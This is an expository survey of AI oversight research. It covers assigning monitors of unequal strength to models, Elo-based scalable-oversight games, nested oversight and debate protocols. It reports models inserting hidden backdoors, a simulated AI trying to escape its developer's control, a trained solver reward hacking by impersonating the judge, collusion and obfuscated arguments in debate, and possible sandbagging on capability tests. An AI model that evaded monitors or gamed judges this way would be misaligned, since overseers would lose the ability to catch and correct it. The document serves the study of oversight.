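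The same aim would probably lead an AI developer to assortative pairing. In the factory, mixing avoids the worst combination, a weak manager with weak workers. If stronger models' faults are harder to detect, the worst combination in monitoring is a weak monitor on a strong model, which mixing creates. In the two invented tables that introduced Becker's rule, the lowest detection rate under assortative pairing is 60% in the first and 50% in the second, compared with 20% and 35% under mixed pairing. A developer mainly worried about its least well monitored model could therefore prefer assortative pairing even where mixed pairing catches more faults in total.

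### Workers who can misrepresent their ability

*The Optimal Assortativity of Teams Inside the Firm* (Kambhampati and Segura-Rodriguez, 2021) starts from a case in which sorting is efficient. Workers have high or low ability and work in pairs. A pair's chance of success is its total effort multiplied by a quality score, and the two workers' abilities are complements in that score. Sorting still earns the manager the most profit if only ability or only effort is hidden, but not always if both are hidden.

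Sorting then gives both types a reason to lie. A low-ability worker needs a larger bonus to exert a given effort, so high-ability workers are tempted to claim low ability. Low-ability workers are tempted to claim high ability to get a better partner. Because pay cannot fall below zero, the manager cannot charge for that partner and has to distort everyone's pay to keep both types honest.

This can cost more than sorting is worth. Suppose the quality score is 0.5 for two high-ability workers, 0.1 for two low-ability workers and 0.29 for a mixed pair. Two sorted pairs then score 0.60 in total and two mixed pairs score 0.58, so complementarity is weak and sorting gains little. Under random pairing with the same bonus for everyone, a worker gains nothing by lying. Kambhampati and Segura-Rodriguez prove that this scheme earns more than sorting when complementarity is weak enough, low-ability pairs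 are far less productive than high-ability ones, and high-ability workers are rare.

An AI developer can usually test its models' abilities, so it does not have to pay them for honest answers. The result would matter more if models could deliberately underperform on those tests and stood to gain from the assignment that followed.

### Panels of monitors

The most useful team model for a developer with several monitors is Chade and Eeckhout's, in which experts pool what they know about an unknown quantity. An expert's precision is the inverse of the variance of its error. If the experts' errors are independent, their precisions add up, and a team's expected squared error is

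1/(τ + x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the members' precisions and τ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand.

In one of their examples, two experts have a precision of 5, two have a precision of 20, and τ is zero.

| Team | Combined precision | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 20 | 25 | 0.040 |
| 20 and 20 | 40 | 0.025 |

Sorting the experts gives a total error of 0.125, while two mixed teams give 0.080. Replacing an expert of precision 5 with one of precision 20 reduces the error by 0.060 if the other team member has precision 5, but by only 0.015 if the other member has precision 20. This reverses Becker's inequality, so the more precise experts should be spread across the teams.

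Sorting can become optimal again if one team's work matters more. Chade and Eeckhout let experts divide their time between two firms and find that both of the best experts should work full-time for the more important firm once its errors count at least 16 times as much. If experts cannot divide their time, the same formula gives a threshold of four times. A developer with panels on two models could similarly weight each model's errors by the stakes of its work. The model with the higher stakes should have the more precise panel, though not necessarily one made up only of the best monitors.

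Correlated errors reduce what a panel can add. Two experts of precision 20 have a combined precision of 40 if their errors are independent, 26.7 if the correlation is 0.5, and 20 if it is 1, which makes the second expert redundant. At a correlation of 0.5, an expert of precision 5 adds nothing to one of precision 20. Mixing strong and weak experts still gives a lower total error across two teams than grouping them by precision (0.10 compared with 0.19), but only because each team gets one good expert. The formula uses the same correlation for every pair, so it cannot represent a panel where some monitors are more closely related than others.

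### When quality multiplies and when it substitutes

Chade and Eeckhout also consider experts who either learn something useful or learn nothing, which is closer to how a monitor catches a fault. Suppose a developer has two strong monitors that each catch 80% of faults and two weak ones that each catch 40%, all independently. It puts a panel of two on each of two equally important models. If either member can raise the alarm, a panel with detection rates m₁ and m₂ catches a share

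m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

of the faults. Mixed panels catch 88% each. Sorted panels catch 96% and 64%, an average of 80%. The monitors are substitutes, because a second strong monitor mostly catches faults that the first has already caught.

To limit false alarms, the developer might instead require both panel members to agree before it stops an agent. The panel then catches m₁m₂. Mixed panels now catch 32% each, while sorted panels catch 64% and 16%, an average of 40%. Changing only the alarm rule has reversed the best assignment. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of production, which Chade and Eeckhout contrast with their own, has the same multiplicative form, and the best assignment in that model also groups the best workers together.

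The same test applies to one monitor and one model. In the knowledge hierarchy, the worker's quality multiplies the solver's only because a better worker frees the solver's time for other workers. If each solver were tied to a single worker, the share of problems solved would be s regardless of what the worker knew, so it would make no difference which solver was paired with which worker.

A strong model's low fault rate can substitute for a good monitor. Suppose a weak model makes 20 faults in 100 tasks and a strong model makes 5. Suppose also that a strong monitor catches 90% of either model's faults and a weak monitor catches 50%. Replacing the weak monitor with the strong one then catches 8 more faults on the weak model but only 2 more on the strong model. The strong monitor therefore prevents more damage on the weak model, unless a fault by the strong model does more than four times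 as much damage as one by the weak model.

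## Oversight games between models of unequal strength

The economic models above assume a formula for how a monitor's quality combines with the quality of what it monitors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates this relationship from the results of games between language models. The paper does not study how to assign monitors to models, but its win formula can be applied to that question. The formula favours mixed pairing when the monitors are weaker than the models, which is the case scalable oversight is concerned with.

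### From win rates to ratings

In each game, one model played a monitor and another played an opponent that tried to defeat it. The paper calls the monitor the Guard and the opponent Houdini. Fourteen models, from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest, played both roles. The researchers ran many games for each combination and recorded how often the monitor won.

They summarised these win rates with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. The chance that a monitor rated M beats an opponent rated A is

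p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − M)/400)).

A monitor with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. A monitor rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, and one rated 400 points higher wins ten. Each model has two ratings per game, one as a monitor and one as an opponent, because a model that is good at deceiving may be poor at catching deception.

The researchers measured general capability with a separate Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The fourteen models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377. A difference of 274 points means the top model should win about 83% of votes against the bottom model.

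### Two plateaus with a slope between them

Engels and colleagues expected general capability to affect skill at a game only over part of its range. Below some level g₁, a model cannot play at all, so small gains in capability don't help. Above a higher level g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between the two, they assume that skill rises in a straight line:

- E(g) = E₁ when g is at most g₁;
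- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E(g) = E₂ when g is at least g₂.

Here g is the general rating, E is the rating in the game, and the slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general rating. Because the models tested may not cover the whole curve, the researchers compared a straight line, a line with a plateau at one end or the other, and the full curve for each game, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

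They tested the idea on a version of Nim in which two players count to 21. Players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending the next turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other.

The ratings showed a lower plateau, where the weakest models often failed to make legal moves, and an upper one, where the strongest reliably played the winning strategy. The first player's upper plateau was higher than the second player's, because no second player, however capable, can beat a competent first player. An oversight game could disadvantage the monitor in the same way, and making the monitor more capable would then not help.

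### Four games with different slopes

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as monitors and try to identify the one player secretly working against them. Each night the hidden player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Both sides played better as the models' general capability increased, and the villagers improved faster.

In Debate, the judge is the monitor and both debaters are opponents. The debate lasts three rounds, and the judge decides without seeing the source text. The questions came from four datasets covering common misconceptions, yes-or-no facts, long reading passages and formal logic. More capable judges did better on all four, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat.

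In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a working program and the monitor has to detect it. The opponents' ratings rose steeply with capability, while the monitors' barely changed. All the opponents were still rated below the monitors, because writing a working backdoor is difficult, but the trend suggests that future opponents could overtake their monitors.

Wargames is a simulated contest between an AI system that tries to escape its developer's control and a monitor that tries to stop it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates events and picks the winner. The team's online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, says that both sides improve, but that the monitors improve faster and more consistently. According to the paper, the researchers changed the rules to try to make more capable opponents do better, but this had little effect.

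| Game | Monitors' slope | Opponents' slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steeper | Positive |
| Debate | Positive | Near zero |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Wargames | Steeper | Shallow, with a noisier fit |

### Nested oversight

A developer with one weak trusted monitor might not want it to oversee a much stronger model directly. In nested scalable oversight, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping, the trusted monitor oversees a model only somewhat stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the second model becomes trusted and oversees a third, and so on until a trusted model oversees the much stronger one.

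Suppose each point of general rating adds one point to both sides' ratings in the game. Let D be the gap in general rating between the first monitor and the target. Let e be the monitor's edge, meaning how far its rating in the game exceeds that of an equally capable opponent. With n equal steps, the opponent in each game is ahead by D/n − e. Every step has to succeed, so the paper's formula for the chance of overall success becomes

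P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − e)/400)]^(−n).

Adding steps makes each contest easier but also creates more chances to fail. The derivative has no closed-form solution, so the researchers calculated P(n) for every n from 1 to 20 and chose the best. The formula gives these values for a gap of 500 points:

| Steps | No edge | Edge of 200 | Edge of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 18.4% | 49.5% |
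| 3 | 2.1% | 16.4% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

The middle case, where two steps are best, is one of the paper's examples. Engels and colleagues prove that if the monitor would have no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step is best for any gap, so nested oversight helps only when the monitor would have that advantage. As the advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points, which gives about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points. In some of the cases they mapped, extra steps raised the chance of success from around 5% to around 95%.

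The estimates for the four games were much less encouraging. For a target 400 points above the first monitor, the conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, all with the best number of steps. Debate's higher rate is close to chance, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random players almost never win.

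In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but one step is best for large gaps because the opponents' steeper slope eventually gives them the advantage. According to the online summary, success is near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but in the paper, success in Debate levels off at about 50%.

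### How far to trust the 400-point estimates

These success rates are calculated from fitted lines. The researchers did not run any nested chains, and their models did not span a 400-point gap. Even a chain that began with the weakest model, rated 1103, would need a target rated 1503, but the strongest opponent tested was rated 1377. The estimates also assume that both sides' ratings keep rising in a straight line beyond the data, with no upper plateau, although the Nim check showed that such plateaus exist.

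The assumption that each overseen model becomes trustworthy is harder to defend. In Backdoor Code, a monitor can win by catching an opponent that has hidden a fault. That is good oversight, but a poor reason to make the opponent the next trusted monitor. For the chain to work, the developer must also correct the model, or at least establish that it will report honestly, and the games only test whether a monitor can defeat a dishonest model.

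The formula also multiplies the success rates of the steps as if they were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps could compound or reduce errors. If one overseer wrongly approved a dishonest model, that model would then oversee the next one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

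### What the win curve implies for assignment

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) notes that results like these lack a theory of how to allocate oversight, and proposes one based on detecting when review hides an agent's real competence. Solving the pairing problem requires only the Elo formula and Becker's rule. The following calculation uses invented ratings and does not come from Engels and colleagues' paper.

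Suppose two monitors have ratings of 1000 and 1200 in some game, and the two models they oversee have ratings of 1400 and 1600. Each model makes one attempt to get past its monitor. The table shows each monitor's chance of catching that attempt.

| | Model at 1400 | Model at 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at 1200 | 24.0% | 9.1% |
| Monitor at 1000 | 9.1% | 3.1% |

Assortative pairing, which matches the stronger monitor with the stronger model and the weaker monitor with the weaker model, yields 0.091 + 0.091 = 0.18 expected catches. Mixed pairing, which swaps the monitors, yields 0.240 + 0.031 = 0.27. Using the better monitor raises the catch rate by about 15 percentage points on the weaker model but only 6 on the stronger one, so monitor strength and model strength are not complements here.

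If the ratings are reversed, so that the monitors are at 1400 and 1600 and the models at 1000 and 1200, assortative pairing yields 0.909 + 0.909 = 1.82 and mixed pairing yields 0.969 + 0.760 = 1.73. Assortative pairing does better here because the better monitor adds 0.15 against the stronger model and only 0.06 against the weaker one.

How much a better monitor helps depends on how its strength compares with its opponent's, because the win curve is S-shaped. Extra points help most when the two sides are even. They add little when the monitor is far behind, because it will lose anyway, and they matter less again once it is far ahead. A stronger opponent therefore reduces the benefit of a better monitor if the monitor is already behind, by moving it further into the flat lower part of the curve, and increases the benefit if the monitor is ahead, by moving it back towards the steep middle.

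In Becker's terms, the value of a pair is F(m − a), where m and a are the monitor's and the model's ratings and F is the win curve. The cross-derivative, −F″(m − a), is positive where the monitor's chance of winning is above 50%, because the curve bends downwards there. Below 50% it is negative, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's lead as a verifier narrowed on stronger models' answers.

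With two monitors and two models, the chance of a catch may be above 50% in some pairs and below 50% in others. The better pairing then depends only on the average ratings. Assortative pairing is better if the monitors' average is higher than the models', and mixed pairing is better if it is lower. For instance, monitors rated 1000 and 1600 should be matched assortatively with models rated 1100 and 1200, even though the weaker monitor is rated below both models. This yields 1.27 expected catches, compared with 1.19 for mixed pairing.

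### When catches are not worth the same

The totals above count each catch equally. If a failure by the stronger model does w times as much harm as one by the weaker model, the totals in the first example become 0.091 + 0.091w for assortative pairing and 0.240 + 0.031w for mixed pairing. Assortative pairing has the higher total when w is above about 2.5.

For other ratings, the threshold is the better monitor's gain on the weaker model divided by its gain on the stronger one. On the Elo curve, this ratio never exceeds 10^(d/400), where d is the difference between the two models' ratings. The limit is about 3.2 for models 200 points apart and 10 for models 400 points apart. If a developer thinks the harm from a failure by the stronger model, divided by the harm from a failure by the weaker one, would exceed this limit, they can choose assortative pairing without knowing how far the monitors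 are behind the models.

If a single miss would be a disaster, a developer needs every monitor to succeed and should maximise the chance of catching both models. In the first example, if the outcomes are independent, that chance is 0.83% with assortative pairing and 0.74% with mixed pairing. The difference is small, but assortative pairing always gives the higher chance on the Elo curve, because the logarithm of the win probability is concave. Nested oversight also requires every step to succeed, and it too assigns the strongest monitor in the chain to the strongest model.

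So if the monitors are weaker than the models, the same win curve supports mixed pairing for a developer who wants to catch as many failures as possible and assortative pairing for one who must catch every one. Neither pairing is safe in this example, since the chance that at least one model gets past its monitor is above 99% either way.

### How the slopes change the answer

These calculations use ratings in the game, which may not reflect differences in general capability. In Debate, the opponents' slope is near zero, so a better judge adds about the same whichever debaters it hears, and it hardly matters which judge is paired with which debaters. In Backdoor Code, the monitors' slope is near zero, so assigning a more capable monitor gives little advantage.

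Backdoor Code also shows that the Elo formula can misrepresent why the stronger side wins. More capable opponents wrote more working backdoors, but the monitors were no more likely to miss these than working backdoors written by weaker models. Much of the opponents' improvement therefore came from better programming rather than better concealment.

A strong monitor can be more useful on a strong model than on a weak one simply because there is more to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model produces a working backdoor in 40% of attempts and a weak model in 20%, and that a strong monitor catches 80% of working backdoors from either model while a weak monitor catches 50%. If each model makes one attempt, pairing strong with strong and weak with weak lets an expected 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 backdoors escape. Swapping the monitors raises this to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 =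 0.24.

This advantage remains even if the strong model produces more working backdoors, as long as they don't become harder to spot. Under the Elo formula, mixed pairing would become the better choice once the opponents' average rating exceeded the monitors'. Before relying on the win curve, a developer should therefore find out whether stronger models attempt more backdoors, succeed in more of their attempts, or hide the backdoors better.

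### What the ratings leave out

The S-shape is an assumption of the Elo formula, not an experimental finding. The formula also gives each monitor a single rating against all opponents, so it cannot represent a monitor that does unusually badly against a closely related model because the two make the same mistakes. Engels and colleagues publish the win rates for all pairs of models, so one could calculate the best assignment directly from those, without fitting ratings.

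Chatbot Arena ratings add another source of error because voters choose the answer they prefer, and a pleasant answer may win without showing much ability. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains why some models did not fit the curve in the Nim check. A developer that ranked its monitors by these ratings could misjudge which is better at oversight and assign the weaker one where it meant to assign the stronger.

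Engels and colleagues prompted the opponents to be adversarial. They would have preferred to train this behavior, but could not do so for many of the proprietary models. A model with hidden aims might behave quite differently. The experiments ran between February and April 2025, and the models they used are now far behind the frontier. We don't know whether the slopes are the same for current models.

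Some 2026 work builds on the paper without repeating its games. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites that paper's analysis of capability gaps and develops a method for overseeing agents during deployment. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to extending it, with an experiment in which models of different strengths negotiate over a used car.

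In an experiment by Coffey and colleagues, a seller knows that a car's transmission is failing and has instructions not to reveal it. A small monitor, a 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, compares the seller's private reasoning with its messages and warns the buyer when it detects concealment. The experiment included 100 negotiations for each combination of buyer, seller and monitoring condition. The warnings made buyers more likely to walk away, but less capable buyers often could not turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some still accepted exploitative deals.

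Engels and colleagues' games end when one side wins, so they don't test what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. The used-car results suggest that the value of an alarm also depends on who receives it. A developer that improved its monitor but sent the alerts to a model unable to act on them might gain very little.

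## Debate between equally capable models before a weaker judge

Debate separates finding faults from judging them. The critic is as capable as the model it argues against, and is often a second copy of it, while the judge may be weaker than both. A developer can therefore use debate without having a trusted monitor as capable as its best model, as long as the judge can follow arguments it could not have produced.

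Debate between equally capable models pairs models and critics assortatively, since the strongest model always faces a critic of its own strength. Judges are scarce, and the evidence on how good they have to be is mixed.

### Why an equal opponent might be enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to train models by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. A human judge picks the copy that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one copy gains the other loses.

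The theoretical argument treats a question as a tree of possible moves. Suppose a claim is true only if every objection has a good reply, every objection to that reply has another, and so on for 20 moves, with two options at each. The tree contains more than a million lines of argument, far too many for a judge to read. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge needs to read only the line they choose, because neither could have done better by choosing differently. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE by refereeing such a debate, but only problems in NP by checking one adviser's proof. Most computer scientists believe NP is a much smaller class.

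Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a judge that saw only six pixels of each image. When debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how the reward sets the debaters against each other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a copy of it criticised the solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that let a bad solution pass would therefore lose reward.

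The reward also affected the critic's behavior more than its instructions did. A version told to confirm correct solutions ended up just as adversarial as one told to argue against every solution as strongly as it could.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because the developer deploys only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They concede that the judge gets an accurate signal only if both sides are really trying to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they want debate training to begin before models become misaligned.

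### When one debater is stronger

The theory assumes perfect play, which real debaters can't manage, so a difference in skill can matter more than the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arguing for the truth gives a debater a 100-point Elo advantage before a particular judge. Between equally skilled debaters, the honest side wins 64% of the time. It wins 85% of the time if it is 200 points stronger than its opponent, but only 36% if it is 200 points weaker, which makes the judge less accurate than a coin toss.

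If each debater is equally likely to be the honest one, the mismatch lowers the judge's overall accuracy only from 64% to 60%. But most of the errors now occur when the stronger debater is wrong, which is the case scalable oversight is supposed to catch. A developer that saved money by using a cheaper critic would lose accuracy in those cases.

Using a copy removes the difference in ability but doesn't make the contest equal. In Kenton and Janzer's experiment, the critic spoke second and could tailor its attack to the solution, whereas the solver had to write something that would survive any attack. Without a length limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques, which persuaded the judge. The researchers had to restrict critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They admit that this may also keep the critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

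### The experiments of 2024

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In most consultancy experiments, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about long stories. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Model judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% accurate with no help, while human judges were 88% and 60% accurate. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge model rated highest. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), judges in consultancy became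 less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because they agreed more often with stronger consultants whether the consultants were right or wrong.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less impressive than it looks. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher on the follow-up work says that Khan and colleagues' AI judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that does this will be right close to 50% of the time whenever the experimenter assigns half of the consultants the wrong answer.

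In that follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a better-calibrated judge and fine-tuned a Llama model to debate against itself on the same kind of reading task. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate was the only method tested in which judge accuracy rose significantly as training made the model more persuasive. The best alternative was double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues expect stronger debaters to keep improving verdicts, provided models' ability to refute arguments keeps pace with their ability to make them.

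In all these reading tasks the judge could have understood the text but wasn't shown it, whereas a weak monitor of a strong model may be unable to understand what it sees. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested this second case by adding mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, with weaker language models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy when the experimenters assigned the consultant its answer, but the advantage was smaller on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On some of those tasks the judge did no better with a debate than by answering the question directly. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only modestly, which fits Engels and colleagues' later finding that debaters' Elo ratings hardly changed with general capability.

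### The critic has to know more than the judge

Experiments with newer models show more clearly when debate helps a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five combinations of debaters and judge on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared debate with open consultancy, in which a single model argues for the answer it gave, so it isn't handicapped by having to defend answers it thinks are wrong.

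The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
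| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Whether the critic was more accurate than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones predicted these results better than the capability gap did. In the last two rows, the critic was not more accurate, so it could not help the judge. The capability gap, measured by how many problems each model can solve, does not explain the results, because the third and fourth rows have almost the same gap but only one shows a benefit (which fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt).

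The judge also has to check the critic's objection. In the first three rows, the judges usually worked through the objection themselves, and their scores came within 3 points of the critic's. In the last two, the judges tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% after a critic's objection.

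*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the same split as a capability threshold the judge must reach. Five combinations are too few to distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the critic and the judge are complements over part of the range. Improving the critic does nothing if the judge doesn't check the critic's claims, but improves the verdict almost one for one if it does. A developer whose critics are already strong might therefore gain more from a slightly better judge than from a better critic. The critic's benefit should disappear again once the judge can evaluate answers as well as the critic can.

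### Training against a judge that never improves

Those experiments measured judges' verdicts, while Kenton and Janzer measured what happens to a model trained on such verdicts. Training against a judge usually leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to fool the judge instead of doing the task. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The solver was a model in the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and its accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

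A solver trained with the judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. The improvement in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters for tasks with no answer key, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

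The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. One critique now gave less protection, but letting the solver reply raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. So, over some range, a developer can make up for a weak judge by having strong models argue more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, replies never measurably changed the judge's accuracy, although that experiment did not involve training.

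The judge was still a bottleneck. In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for accuracy. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, so it could evidently work out more than it could convey to the judge.

It is less clear whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Kenton and colleagues did no better with a fixed critic than with the judge alone, and conclude that training both solver and critic is essential. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who optimised models by generating several answers and keeping the best, and found that improving the critic as well added little. In a training experiment much like DeepMind's, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

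All of this concerns problems with a single checkable answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to tell from good reasoning on tasks that involve value judgements.

### Arguments that an equal opponent cannot refute

A dishonest debater can produce a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but has nothing specific to show the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It can arise between equally capable debaters because creating such an argument can be much easier than finding its flaw, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring their product.

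Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks the probability it thinks is most mistaken, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is false. An estimator that can't find the false step can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of only 37%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no obvious mistake to exploit.

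In the same example, an honest argument with 100 sound steps would also get 37% if the estimator couldn't tell it from the flawed one. The theoretical guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. When an argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. An argument supported by several independent lines of evidence is more likely to be stable than a long chain of deductions, so the protocol may work least well for some of the reasoning that is hardest to check.

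Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, implemented the protocol on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers, using language models and reinforcement learning. They report that the incentives were misaligned in practice, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Judges who already believe the model

A judge that knows the model is usually right may stop evaluating its answers. Recchia and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper, describe a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, so their supervision made the results worse. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

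In the main study, people could check the model's answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier Anthropic experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. The researchers suspect that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This strategy raises accuracy only while people know things the model doesn't.

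Debate can partly keep the judge from deferring to the model, because the judge need not know which side the model favours. But in the proposer-critic format that most of these experiments use, the judge knows which answer the model gave. In the preliminary experiment, reading both sides helped people in the cases where the model was wrong. The researchers did not test longer debates, and they say their results cast little doubt on scalable oversight in general.

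### Debate as a way to monitor agents

Most debate research is about answers to questions. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses debate to monitor agents for misbehaviour. It compares five monitor models using five strategies, including questioning the agent and several forms of debate, on two types of task.

The best strategy depended on the monitor. GPT-5 did well by reading the agent's record directly and gained nothing from more elaborate strategies. GPT-4o gained 0.31 in AUC from blind debate, in which the judge reads the debaters' arguments but not the record. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker monitors, improved less with every strategy.

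The gains were largest for monitors in the middle of the capability range. A strong monitor can find the problem itself, and a weak one can't make much use of the help, as with the judges that summarised their critics. This suggests that adding debaters may not be enough to make a very weak trusted monitor adequate. On tasks where agents might cheat to get a reward, the agent's reasoning sometimes misled the judge, which may be why blind debate had the highest average score across models.

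### Letting the debaters agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the adversarial reward. Two models that have given different answers look for the source of their disagreement, and after each exchange either can adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

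The experiment used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models had disagreed. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In double consultancy, the judge read independent arguments from both models. The last row shows how often the better of the two models was initially right.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
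| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs, disagreement resolution scored 62.1%, while debate scored 49.2%, about what a judge would get by picking one of the two answers at random. But always choosing the better model's answer would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the methods. For GPT-4o and Claude, two separate opinions beat both kinds of discussion. It is more accurate to say that debate did badly here than that collaboration did well.

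Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge is less capable than at least one of the two models, and for their stronger result less capable than both. They also assume that a judge with no ability chooses between two conflicting answers at random, and that any judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the models agree. The comparison with debate then takes one line. Let T be the share of discussions that end in agreement on the right answer and F the share that end in agreement on the wrong one. If the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute with probability q, its accuracy is q under debate and T + q(1 − T − F) under disagreement resolution. The second is higher when

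T / (T + F) > q.

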